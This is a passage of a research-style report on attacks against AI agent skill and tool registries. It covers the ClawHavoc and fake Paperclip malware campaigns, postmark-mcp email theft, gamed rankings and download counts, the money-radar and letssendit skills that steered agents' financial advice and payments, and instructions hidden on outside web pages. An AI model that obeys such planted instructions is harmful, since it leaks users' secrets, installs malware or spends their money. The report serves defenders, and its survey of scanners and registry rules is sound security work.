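The two studies used different skills and search software, and they also set the attacker different tasks. In MetaCascade, a skill only had to appear among the candidates and be more appealing than the rest, whereas in CORSA it had to come first and carry an instruction that the agent would obey. Search may therefore filter out planted instructions fairly well but gamed metadata poorly, because a gamed description can match the request perfectly.

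The protection also depends on the kind of poisoning. A description that tells the agent to read a private file before every task now works only if a search returns it. Tool shadowing could still work more often. Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator, for example, had a description about where to send emails, so a keyword search for "email" might well return it alongside the legitimate email tool.

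A long conversation weakens the protection further. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems keep a tool available after the model has found it, so a poisoned description that matches one request can still affect later ones.

### What researchers have tested on real systems

The researchers ran all of these attacks on systems they built themselves, sometimes with commercial parts such as OpenAI's embedding models, and not on Anthropic's or OpenAI's live tool search. The companies' figures cover token use and accuracy with ordinary tools, not attacks.

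Keyword search doesn't look safer than embeddings. Najjar and colleagues tuned skills containing one harmful script for different search methods. Those tuned for BM25, the keyword-search formula that Anthropic offers, ranked first in 51.8% of cases and succeeded in 31.4%, compared with 26.5% and 16.4% for those tuned for an OpenAI embedding model. But in these tests the search received the user's task, whereas Claude writes its own query. A short query such as "weather" might be easier for an attacker to predict, or it might match so many tools that the order of the results determines which ones Claude sees. Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain how its pattern search orders results.

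Researchers have come closest to testing a real ranking with ClawHub. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) altered 100 of its skills by adding about 20 tokens of text chosen to match a category such as "travel". With an OpenAI embedding model, 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten, but each competed with only 20 others, so about half would have done so by chance. The 56% that reached the top three are stronger evidence, since chance would put only about one in seven there.

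Saha and colleagues then used a ClawHub-style formula that adds up keyword relevance, similarity of meaning and popularity:

$$S = S_{\text{keywords}} + S_{\text{meaning}} + 0.08\,\log(1 + \text{downloads})$$

Altered skills with 579 downloads, the average in the sample, beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. Popularity offers limited protection because the score uses the logarithm of downloads. If that logarithm is natural, a skill with 41,665 downloads, the most in the dataset, would score only 0.34 points more than one with 579. Downloads affect new skills more. An altered skill with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch but 40% an hour later.

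The researchers calculated these rankings themselves and didn't publish the altered skills. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) shows ClawHub's live results for one query, "install Financial Search Engine". The skill with exactly that name scored 3.134, and the runner-up scored 1.369. At least five of the top ten were versions of another skill, Multi Search Engine, so near-copies can take up much of a results page without anything as elaborate as ToolFlood.

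## What has gone wrong in real registries?

Criminals have used registries mainly to spread ordinary malware. They publish skills and servers under familiar-looking names, with text that persuades a user or an agent to install a program that steals passwords and keys. Hardly any publicly reported attacks rely on a tool's description alone, although researchers have tested that method thoroughly.

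### ClawHavoc

The best-documented campaign hit ClawHub in early 2026. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by a Chinese security company's emergency response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. The security company Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

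Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an attacker could publish on ClawHub with only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

The attackers chose names that people would search for or type by mistake. Koi found 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Another 111 offered cryptocurrency tools, 57 offered YouTube utilities, and 28 posed as automatic updaters. Many names differed only in a random ending, so one template could produce dozens of listings in the registry.

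A typical attack went like this:

1. The user installed a skill that looked professional. Its documentation might run to 500 lines or more, which Antiy CERT suspects an AI model wrote.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" claimed that the skill needed a helper program.
3. On Windows, the user downloaded the program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, the user pasted in a command that fetched it from the attackers' server.
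4. The program searched the machine for secrets and sent them to the attackers.

The Mac program belonged to a family called Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys for remote machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The false instructions can trick people as well as agents.

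Six of the malicious skills that Koi found used other methods. One posed as a weather tool, read the agent's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside address. Two others offered a working search of a betting market, but their code also gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search.

The campaign continued after the registry removed malicious skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake copy of ClawHub's command-line program that the registry took down on 3 February. A variant called "clawdhub1" was still available and had nearly 100 installations.

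### Three counts of one campaign

Three totals for ClawHavoc circulate, and in date order they don't rise steadily:

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the count covers | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub when Koi checked | Koi |
| 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | Antiy CERT |
| 16 February | 824 | A registry that had grown to over 10,700 skills | Koi |

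The first count includes six skills that weren't part of ClawHavoc. The count rose to 824 partly because the registry grew. If all 483 additional detections were among the roughly 7,800 skills that ClawHub had gained, about 6% of the new skills were malicious, compared with 12% of the original set.

The 1,184 packages came from twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 90% of them (677 and 390). Antiy CERT also reports that ClawHub held 3,498 skills after the clean-up. That count excludes most of the malicious packages, so dividing 1,184 by it would give a misleading 34%.

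Antiy's total may also include several versions of the same skill. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. The team counted each skill once, regardless of version, and their scanner raised a critical warning for 534. That is fewer than half of Antiy's total two days later, so the two teams probably counted different things.

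### Faked popularity

Li and colleagues write that the ClawHavoc attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones, but Koi's original disclosure doesn't mention this. Demonstrations by security researchers are better evidence that inflation is possible and that it attracts real users.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, ran the first experiment in early 2026, when the registry was still called ClawdHub. According to 404 Media, he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do". He told The Stack that he then used a script to request it repeatedly until its download count passed 4,000. The registry didn't limit the requests or check whether they came from the same person. The skill contained a harmless backdoor, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped.

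By March, ClawHub had limited how often a person could add to a skill's download count. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes how the company's researchers got around this by using an internal function that ClawHub's developers had left open to the public. Anyone could call it to raise any skill's count without limit. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 fake downloads, and the skill ranked first in its category within minutes.

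Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. It sent only the user's name and network domain back to the researchers, but a criminal could have taken much more. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within a day of the report.

In a single trial, Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked the researchers' skill and explained that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculates partly from downloads. This is metadata gaming on a live registry. The researchers didn't publish a similar skill without fake downloads, so they can't show how many of the 3,900 runs the fake downloads caused.

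Li and colleagues recount that in February 2026, the security company Mitiga used the same tactic outside ClawHub, inflating the download count and reputation score of a skill on skills.sh, another large registry.

### postmark-mcp

Koi describes postmark-mcp, which it found in September 2025, as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The server let an agent send emails through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official project and uploaded it under the same name to npm, a large JavaScript package registry.

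The first 15 versions worked as promised. The next one, version 1.0.16, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server. The theft didn't involve the tool's description. The code added the recipient after the agent had made a normal call, so the agent couldn't have noticed.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and its malicious version to 17 September. If these dates are right, the server was harmless for only two days, and users trusted it mainly because of Postmark's name. That would conflict with Koi's account, in which developers had come to rely on the tool before it became malicious.

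The scale is uncertain too. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox gives 1,643 downloads in total, which would mean that downloads didn't stay at Koi's weekly rate for long. The publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact, but that didn't remove it from machines where it was already installed.

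### The campaigns of spring and summer 2026

In March 2026, the security company Zscaler found a skill called DeepSeek-Claw, which was presented as a way to connect OpenClaw to the AI models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wani (2026), in *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader*, explains that the skill's instructions gave two ways to install it. One was a Windows command that installed Remcos, a program that records keystrokes and gives an attacker remote control. The other was a manual installation that installed GhostLoader, which steals passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Either a developer or an agent could carry out the instructions.

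CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (May 2026)*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, includes the case among that month's cybercrime. Neither account gives the number of victims. The skill sat in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, so the attacker didn't need to list it on ClawHub.

A much larger operation also started from GitHub. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared over 600 times in public registries. The Hacker News (2026) lists Glama, LobeHub, MCP.so and MCP Market among the affected registries. An agent looking for, say, a free server for shopping at Walmart could also find one of these repositories by itself and pass the attacker's instructions on to its user.

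Island measured more than 14 million downloads across all 7,600 repositories, but most of those repositories had nothing to do with agents. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) records that researchers observed a similar use of lookalike MCP servers to steal credentials over four months.

In July, an attacker exploited the gap between building a reputation and using it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign, which imitated the AI tool Paperclip:

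| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied Paperclip's code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
| 5 July | Unaltered copies of Paperclip's skills began collecting installs on skills.sh |
| 11 July | The attacker added harmful setup instructions, and the skills reached number 8 on the site's trending list |
| 2 August | The platforms removed the skills, which by then showed over 1.7 million installs |

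The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command downloaded and ran a program that searched over 100 locations for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a warning against the genuine package.

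Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The install counter doesn't identify separate users, and the total of 1.7 million adds up installs of several skills that often referred to one another.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main Python software registry. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other in under one hour. The skills remained harmful for about three weeks, although skills.sh and GitHub acted within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. Li and colleagues note that copies also survived on users' machines and in other catalogues.

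### How common are malicious skills?

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious or unsafe range from 0.16% to 26.1%. The highest comes from a January 2026 study that Li and colleagues cite. Unit 42 (2026) cites another high figure from the security company Bitdefender.

| What was counted | Share | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with at least one security weakness | 26.1% | 42,447 |
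| Skills with a malicious payload, by Bitdefender's estimate | About 17% | Skills from ClawHub's first weeks |
| Skills for which Snyk's scanner gave a critical warning | 13.4% | 3,984 |
| Malicious skills in Koi's first count | 11.9% | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills in Koi's later count | 7.7% | Over 10,700 |
| Malicious skills that Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand | 1.9% | 3,984 |
| Malicious skills confirmed from their behaviour | 0.16% | 98,380 |

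Much of the range comes from what each study counted. An honest author who handles passwords carelessly may produce a skill with a weakness, so the 26.1% doesn't measure malice. A scanner's warning isn't proof either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at the security company Snyk, reported 534 critical warnings and 76 confirmed cases from the same collection. They didn't have time to check every warning, so the true share was probably between 1.9% and 13.4%.

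The rates also depend on when and where researchers looked. Most of the high figures describe ClawHub during or just after the ClawHavoc uploads. The 0.16% figure represents 157 malicious skills from two platforms. Counting only skills that researchers observed behaving harmfully also lowers the figure, since a skill may do nothing harmful until its publisher activates it.

A few busy attackers can also change the result. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 of those 157 skills came from a single upload of fake brand-name skills. Its own dataset contains 703 malicious skills collected from registries and sharing sites, 81% of them published by two accounts. Because these are known cases with no matching total of skills checked, they can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are.

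A user's apparent risk depends heavily on the estimate. If someone installs ten skills at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 72% at Koi's first rate and 1.6% at the lowest rate in the table.

People don't install skills at random, however. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh in February, which suggested that popular skills were fairly safe. But five months later, the fake Paperclip skills were on that site's trending list.

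### Flaws in honest software

Some failures don't require a malicious tool. Li and Gao, for example, scanned MCP servers and found far more with exploitable flaws than with suspicious descriptions.

Many remote servers also let anybody use them. Of the 332,130 addresses that Pouryousef and colleagues contacted, 31% listed their tools without requiring credentials. The share among working servers would be higher if some of the other addresses were dead. A server that offers access to a company's database needs a login, but a public weather service may be safe without one.

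The software around the tools has flaws too, as ClawHub's download counter showed. Li and colleagues describe two in Claude Code that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. One let a malicious code project run commands on the user's machine before the user was asked whether to trust it. The same project could also approve its own MCP servers. The other could send the user's login tokens to an attacker. Anthropic has fixed both.

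These figures and flaws show only what an attacker could do, so they can't be added to the counts of malicious skills.

### How much of the harm came from text?

Text had a role in almost every real attack, but malicious code usually did the damage:

| Case | What the text did | What did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Lookalike names attracted users, and fake prerequisites got them to install a program | Malware |
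| postmark-mcp | A copied name attracted users | One line of code |
| DeepSeek-Claw | Installation instructions led to a harmful program | Malware |
| Fake Paperclip skills | A setup guide told agents to run a remote program | Malware |
| money-radar | Instructions told agents which financial links to recommend | Text |
| letssendit | Instructions told agents to pay into a shared fund | Text |

Unit 42 found five malicious skills, including money-radar and letssendit, that ClawHub hadn't blocked between February and May 2026, after the registry had begun screening uploads. money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to use the affiliate links in it, which earn the publisher a commission. The publisher could change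 the recommendations at any time by editing the list.

letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator would then buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and could sell at a profit once outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how much money either scheme made.

Even in these two cases, the harmful instructions were in the body of the skill, not in its name or description. None of the six cases worked like Invariant Labs' calculator, whose description alone made an agent misuse its other tools. The confirmed harm caused directly by metadata is therefore close to zero, although metadata did attract users, which made the other harm possible.

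Estimates of how often malicious skills use prompt injection differ, partly because researchers label the same trick differently. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their 76 confirmed malicious skills, all of which contained malicious code. Guo and colleagues say it was nearly absent from their 703, of which 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. Yet their example of how prompt injection reached skills is a fake prerequisite. Prompt injection is common if the term includes false installation instructions like these, but rare if it covers only attempts to override an agent's instructions or goals.

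The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that text-only attacks are rare. Most of the reports come from security companies that look for malware, and a text-only attack leaves no malicious program for them to find. Attackers also keep the published files clean. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that passed the registry's antivirus check because they only sent users to a convincing fake download site.

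In June 2026, researchers at the company Air Security showed that a skill with clean files can still be used to take over agents, as Li and colleagues recount. Their skill told agents to consult a web page for its documentation. After the skill passed review in a community collection, the researchers changed the instructions on that page. They advertised the skill on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or 12%, rely on outside instructions that somebody could change in the same way.

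Victims may not find any trace of the attack either. Mitiga's skill on skills.sh, disguised as a testing tool, copied a developer's entire codebase to an outside server after four exchanges with the user and left the audit log empty.

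## What can registries and platforms do?

Registries and platforms can check who published a tool, forbid manipulative descriptions, and remove malware once somebody finds it. They have much more trouble telling an honest listing from a dishonest one. In a test of six scanners, the most accurate of those used by skill registries missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones.

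### Publisher identity and names

Publishers must prove their identity in one of three ways before they can add a server to the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry. They can log in through GitHub, which lets them publish under names that begin with `io.github.` and their username. If they own a domain such as example.com, they can put a public key in its DNS records or in a file on its website, and then publish under names that begin with `com.example`. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, so an ordinary member can't overwrite its servers.

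This check covers only the part of the name before the slash. A stranger with a free GitHub account could still publish `io.github.stranger/postmark-mcp`, and a user in a hurry might not notice who owns it. *MCP-38* recommends that registries reserve or verify popular server names. The official registry's *Terms of Service* forbid publishers from falsely implying that another company is behind a server, but this rule can be enforced only after somebody notices a violation.

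The registry also doesn't check that a publisher controls the web address of a remote server. According to Model Context Protocol, the name `com.example/weather` proves control of example.com, but the server itself may be on any domain. For software packages, the registry checks that the package carries the same name as the listing. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw in that check, which version 1.7.9 fixed. If the outside registry that stored a container image was refusing requests because of heavy traffic, the MCP Registry skipped the check and accepted the listing.

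Anthropic and OpenAI set stricter requirements for their directories. Anthropic requires developers to own or control every domain their software connects to. OpenAI accepts submissions only from verified people and organisations, and rejects plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to somebody else's service. That rule would have excluded the fake postmark-mcp server if a reviewer had noticed that its publisher wasn't Postmark.

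### What the written rules forbid

OpenAI now calls the entries in its directory "plugins". A plugin can contain MCP servers, skills or both. The "Fair play" clause in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibits any text that would "manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins or their tools". Other clauses prohibit comparisons with competitors, unverifiable claims, and tool names such as `best` or `official`. A description also must not recommend using the tool more broadly than its purpose and the user's request justify.

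Anthropic's Software Directory Policy (2026) has similar rules: descriptions must "precisely match actual functionality" and must not interfere with Claude's use of other tools. Its review criteria put this more simply: "Describe what the tool does, and don't tell Claude how to behave." Reviewers reject descriptions that promote products or services.

| | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory | Official MCP Registry |
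|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | No comparisons or unverifiable claims | No promotion of products or services | No off-topic marketing |
| Steering the model | No favouring one plugin over others | No interference with other tools | No specific rule |
| Accuracy | Descriptions must match behaviour | Descriptions must match behaviour | No intentionally misleading data |
| Hidden instructions | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |
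| Advertisements inside the tool | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |

Exa told models in its tool description that they "MUST use this tool" for anything related to code, which would probably break OpenAI's rule against overly broad use. But both companies also require developers to explain in the description when the model should use the tool, so reviewers still have to decide whether an instruction is useful guidance or an attempt to steer the model.

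Anthropic also forbids software from directing Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources. This rule addresses the method used by money-radar and in Air Security's demonstration, where the published files stayed clean but the agent consulted a web page that the publisher controlled.

Anthropic and OpenAI both require tool annotations. A false annotation can help an attacker because Claude can run a tool marked as read-only without asking the user each time, whereas it always asks before running one marked as destructive. OpenAI checks annotations automatically and lets developers appeal.

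Little is known about enforcement, and neither company's rules include figures for rejections or removals. Anthropic scans each submitted server automatically and lists it by default as a "Community" connector. It may then select especially useful ones for a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test every tool. A Community connector can therefore reach users before any person has tested it, and its tools run the same way as a Verified connector's.

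Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users of the official MCP Registry to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They count a listing as spam if its description is stuffed with marketing copy and the software does something unrelated. They don't remove servers for being buggy or insecure, or for duplicating other servers.

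Even the rule on broken servers seems to have had limited effect, since more than a third of the servers in Afsar's random sample failed to start without repairs.

Model Context Protocol limits a server's registry description to 100 characters, which leaves little room for promotional claims. But the limit doesn't apply to the descriptions of individual tools, which are the ones the model reads.

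The official MCP registry leaves security scanning to others. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, package registries such as npm should scan the code, and marketplaces that copy the listings can add their own checks and ratings. Applications are supposed to get their tools from those marketplaces, not directly from the official registry. Manipulative tool descriptions can still go unchecked, because package registries have little reason to look for them and marketplaces may not scan at all.

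### How accurate are the scanners?

Some scanners use only fixed rules, such as a search for commands that download and run a program. Others also ask a language model to judge the listing. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. They ran the scanners that need a language model with three different models.

The table shows each scanner in its most accurate configuration. The last column applies each scanner's false-alarm rate to an imaginary registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious.

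| Scanner | Used by | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | False alarms among 10,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% | 0 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% | 840 |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% | 2,200 |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% | 1,760 |
| skill-vetter | No registry | 7.0% | 6.3% | 620 |
| skillscan-security | No registry | 14.9% | 50.4% | 4,990 |

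In the imaginary registry, skill-scanner would catch 95 of the 100 malicious skills, but about 19 of every 20 skills it flagged would be harmless. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose more than a sixth of its harmless ones. Even skill-vetter would flag more than six harmless skills for each malicious one it caught.

Flag rates are also high in practice. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published scan reports and found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the registry's skills.

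The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local settings, which accounted for 36% of the findings the researchers examined. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill for making phone calls, because it logged in the normal way, by sending its access key to ClawCall, the service that had issued the key.

Scanners that used a language model often found the harmful part of a skill but let the skill through, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. For example, skill-vetter detected instructions to bias an AI's evaluations towards one vendor, but classified them as dishonest output rather than an attack. AI-Infra-Guard similarly dismissed instructions to bias company valuations. A scanner built to find security threats may therefore pass a gamed description even when it has interpreted the description correctly.

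A scanner's verdict on the same skill can also change from one run to the next. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs for 64.3% of the skills in one dataset collected from real registries. A publisher whose skill failed such a scan might get it approved by resubmitting it.

Cost isn't the main obstacle to scanning skills. The language-model scans cost $0.0004 to $0.55 per skill, so scanning all 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected would cost about $34 to $47,000. The more expensive scans weren't more accurate.

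### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the test. In Yang and colleagues' main test, skill-vetter missed 7.0% of malicious skills with its best-performing model. With the same model, it missed about 109 of 154 (71%) on SkillSafetyBench, a separate benchmark.

Rewriting skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors already found cut false alarms with GPT-5.4 from about 66 to 9 on one set of 150 harmless skills, and also reduced misses. On SkillSafetyBench, misses fell from about 52 to 32 with GPT-5.4 but rose slightly with the model that had previously done best.

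Developers' own tests can look better than independent ones. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), from the team behind AI-Infra-Guard, introduced the SkillTrustBench benchmark and reported F1 scores above 0.98 for the team's scanner when it used the strongest models. F1 combines the share of malicious skills a scanner catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Yang and colleagues got 0.865 for the same scanner on a sample from the same benchmark. They used a different model, and the developers used a looser version of the score, so the gap doesn't mean either result is wrong.

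Guo and colleagues found that the ranking of scanners can nearly reverse depending on the test material. On their full benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged only 4 harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% but flagged 937 harmless skills. VirusTotal was among the best scanners when tested only on the malicious skills collected from real registries. Those skills came mostly from two accounts, so a scanner that recognised a few campaigns could do well on them.

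Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. The three were VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and SkillSpector. They rarely agreed:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| Exactly one | 29,153 | 43.2% |
| Exactly two | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

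A registry that blocked every skill flagged by at least one of the three scanners would lose more than half its catalogue. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would stop 468 and probably miss most of the malicious ones. Any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks at what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. ClawHub combines their results with other information, such as where a skill came from, and has a language model make the final classification. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, and SkillSpector had flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious.

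These verdicts are automated, so the study measures disagreement, not accuracy. Employees of the foundation behind ClawHub and of NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, wrote the study, and they say that no single scanner should decide whether to block a skill. The combined system still labelled 37.8% of skills suspicious, including a controller for Roku televisions by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer. If more than a third of the catalogue carries a warning, many users will probably learn to ignore it.

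Human review can't settle every case either. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 skills that detectors had flagged in real marketplaces. They classified 131 as malicious, 80 as security-testing tools or similar, and 27 as harmless, but couldn't agree on the other 121, about a third. Scanners are therefore more useful for deciding what people should review first than for making final decisions, and a registry still needs a policy for the cases people can't resolve.

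### Fairer ranking

When ranking the listings it has accepted, a registry can give less weight to signals that providers can buy or fake, such as downloads and stars. Counting only installs from verified accounts would make each fake install more expensive, but it would also favour established providers, because even a good new tool starts with no installs.

Platforms could also use complaints as a signal. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes that platforms lower a merchant's reputation and sales when buyers complain. The platform doesn't need to know which claims are true, but it must set the penalty high enough to make lying unprofitable. In the paper's simulation, telling the merchant's AI model about the penalty wasn't enough. The model also needed a step that made it reconsider its claims whenever its score fell, and a real vendor could leave that step out. Complaints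 also depend on users noticing the problem and knowing which tool caused it, and rivals could file false ones.

Varying the order of the list would be fairer to providers, because models prefer the first tool listed and its provider would no longer get extra calls for its position. But it doesn't help users find a good tool. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question in their *Toolflation* experiment, and buyers facing the Gemini sellers still did little better than chance.

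Tang and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. A platform that runs tools or relays calls to them can see what they return, so it could publish a record of those results next to each tool's description. An agent could then check how often a tool had actually returned a price, instead of trusting the claim that it does.

Economic work from 1981 by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, which Tang and colleagues cite, suggests that this would also change providers' incentives. Suppose three weather tools can forecast 14, 7 and 3 days ahead, and each provider can choose whether to publish a verified record. The first provider publishes because its record is the best. Agents then expect the two tools without published records to average 5 days, so the second provider gains by publishing its 7. Because anyone can check the published records, agents can infer from the third provider's silence that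 its tool is the worst.

In the *Toolflation* market, a record would have exposed the database of sellers' contact details that posed as a product scraper, because it returned none of the twelve product fields. But Tang and colleagues didn't test what buyers do when they can see such records, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The proposal also has several practical limits:

- **Access to calls.** The official MCP Registry stores only listings and never sees what a tool returns. It would have to run tests itself or rely on other platforms.
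- **The cost of testing.** Tang and colleagues needed 300 runs for each of their two platforms to test ten tools on thirty targets, and wrote the inputs by hand. Many servers in a large registry would also need login details.
- **Truth.** A record of which fields a tool returns doesn't show that the values are correct. A tool that invented its forecasts would have a perfect record.
- **Hidden harm.** postmark-mcp sent every email as requested, so its record would have looked fine while it copied the emails to its publisher.

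Providers can also adapt to the test. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) points out that AI agents in reputation systems can optimise for whatever an evaluation measures, and that skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another. A single overall score for a tool could therefore mislead. A weather service might be excellent for Europe and useless for Kenya, so a useful record would have to rate the two regions separately.

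Published records would therefore probably do most against exaggerated claims about what a tool can do, and little against theft.

### Signatures, versions and later changes

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since it was signed. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. ClawHub had proposed signing skills but hadn't implemented it when Koc and colleagues described its checks.

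A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the content is honest. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had signed every version, the signature on the one that stole emails would have been as valid as those on the 15 harmless versions before it. Signing does make it harder for a publisher to deny having published dishonest content.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the publisher approved the release, because somebody may have stolen the key. Model Context Protocol warns that the token an organisation uses to log in to the registry can publish or overwrite any server under the organisation's name. If someone stole that token, users would still see the organisation listed as the publisher, because the registry checks only the token, not who is using it.

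Version records help people discover changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers can't edit a version's metadata after releasing it and have to publish a new version instead, which leaves a public history. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used this history to study 21,643 servers. Among those with several versions, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their remote server to a different host while keeping the same identity in the registry, and MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

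Most of these changes are probably routine, such as a new feature or a cheaper hosting company, so a platform that sent every change back for review would spend most of its time on honest updates. It could concentrate on riskier changes, such as a new host, a new input that asks for private data, or a description that starts to mention other tools.

The history also misses some changes, because it covers only the registry's entry and a remote server can send different tool descriptions without publishing a new version. To catch these changes, a platform would have to repeatedly fetch each server's current tools and compare them with the ones it approved. Even then, a server that recognised the platform's requests could send it a clean description and send users a poisoned one, so the agent's own software has to check what it receives too.

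### Removal

The MCP Registry relies largely on users to report bad listings. They have to report the package to the registry that hosts it, such as npm, and also open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they mark the server as "deleted", though its metadata normally remains available through the registry's API. Other catalogues may then remove their copies, but Model Context Protocol does not require them to.

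A new listing can spread automatically, but its removal depends on each catalogue's owner. Marketplaces could fix part of this by checking for deletions whenever they check for new entries. Users who have already installed the tool will still have it, so they need a separate warning.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more control because they run both the directory and the application that uses it. Both can remove approved software that breaks their rules, but neither commits in those rules to how quickly it will act.

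### The costs of strict curation

The best argument for strict curation is that vendors' directories are small enough to review properly. Anthropic's had just over 950 connectors in July 2026, while the official registry had more than 24,000 servers a month later. The best-documented malicious listings of 2025 and 2026 also appeared in open registries such as ClawHub, skills.sh and npm, not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directories. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that curation works, because smaller directories attract fewer attackers and the companies don't publish what they find.

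Curation slows honest developers down. A full review requires a working test account, documentation and a person's time. Anthropic avoids this delay for most connectors by listing them after an automatic scan. False alarms add to the delay. At skill-scanner's false-alarm rate, more than one in six honest submissions would need an appeal or a second review.

Strict rules can also exclude useful, harmless tools. Anthropic doesn't accept software that is mainly for generating images with AI. OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell digital products or subscriptions, and its ban on unofficial connectors would exclude one that a volunteer built in good faith for a service that has no connector of its own.

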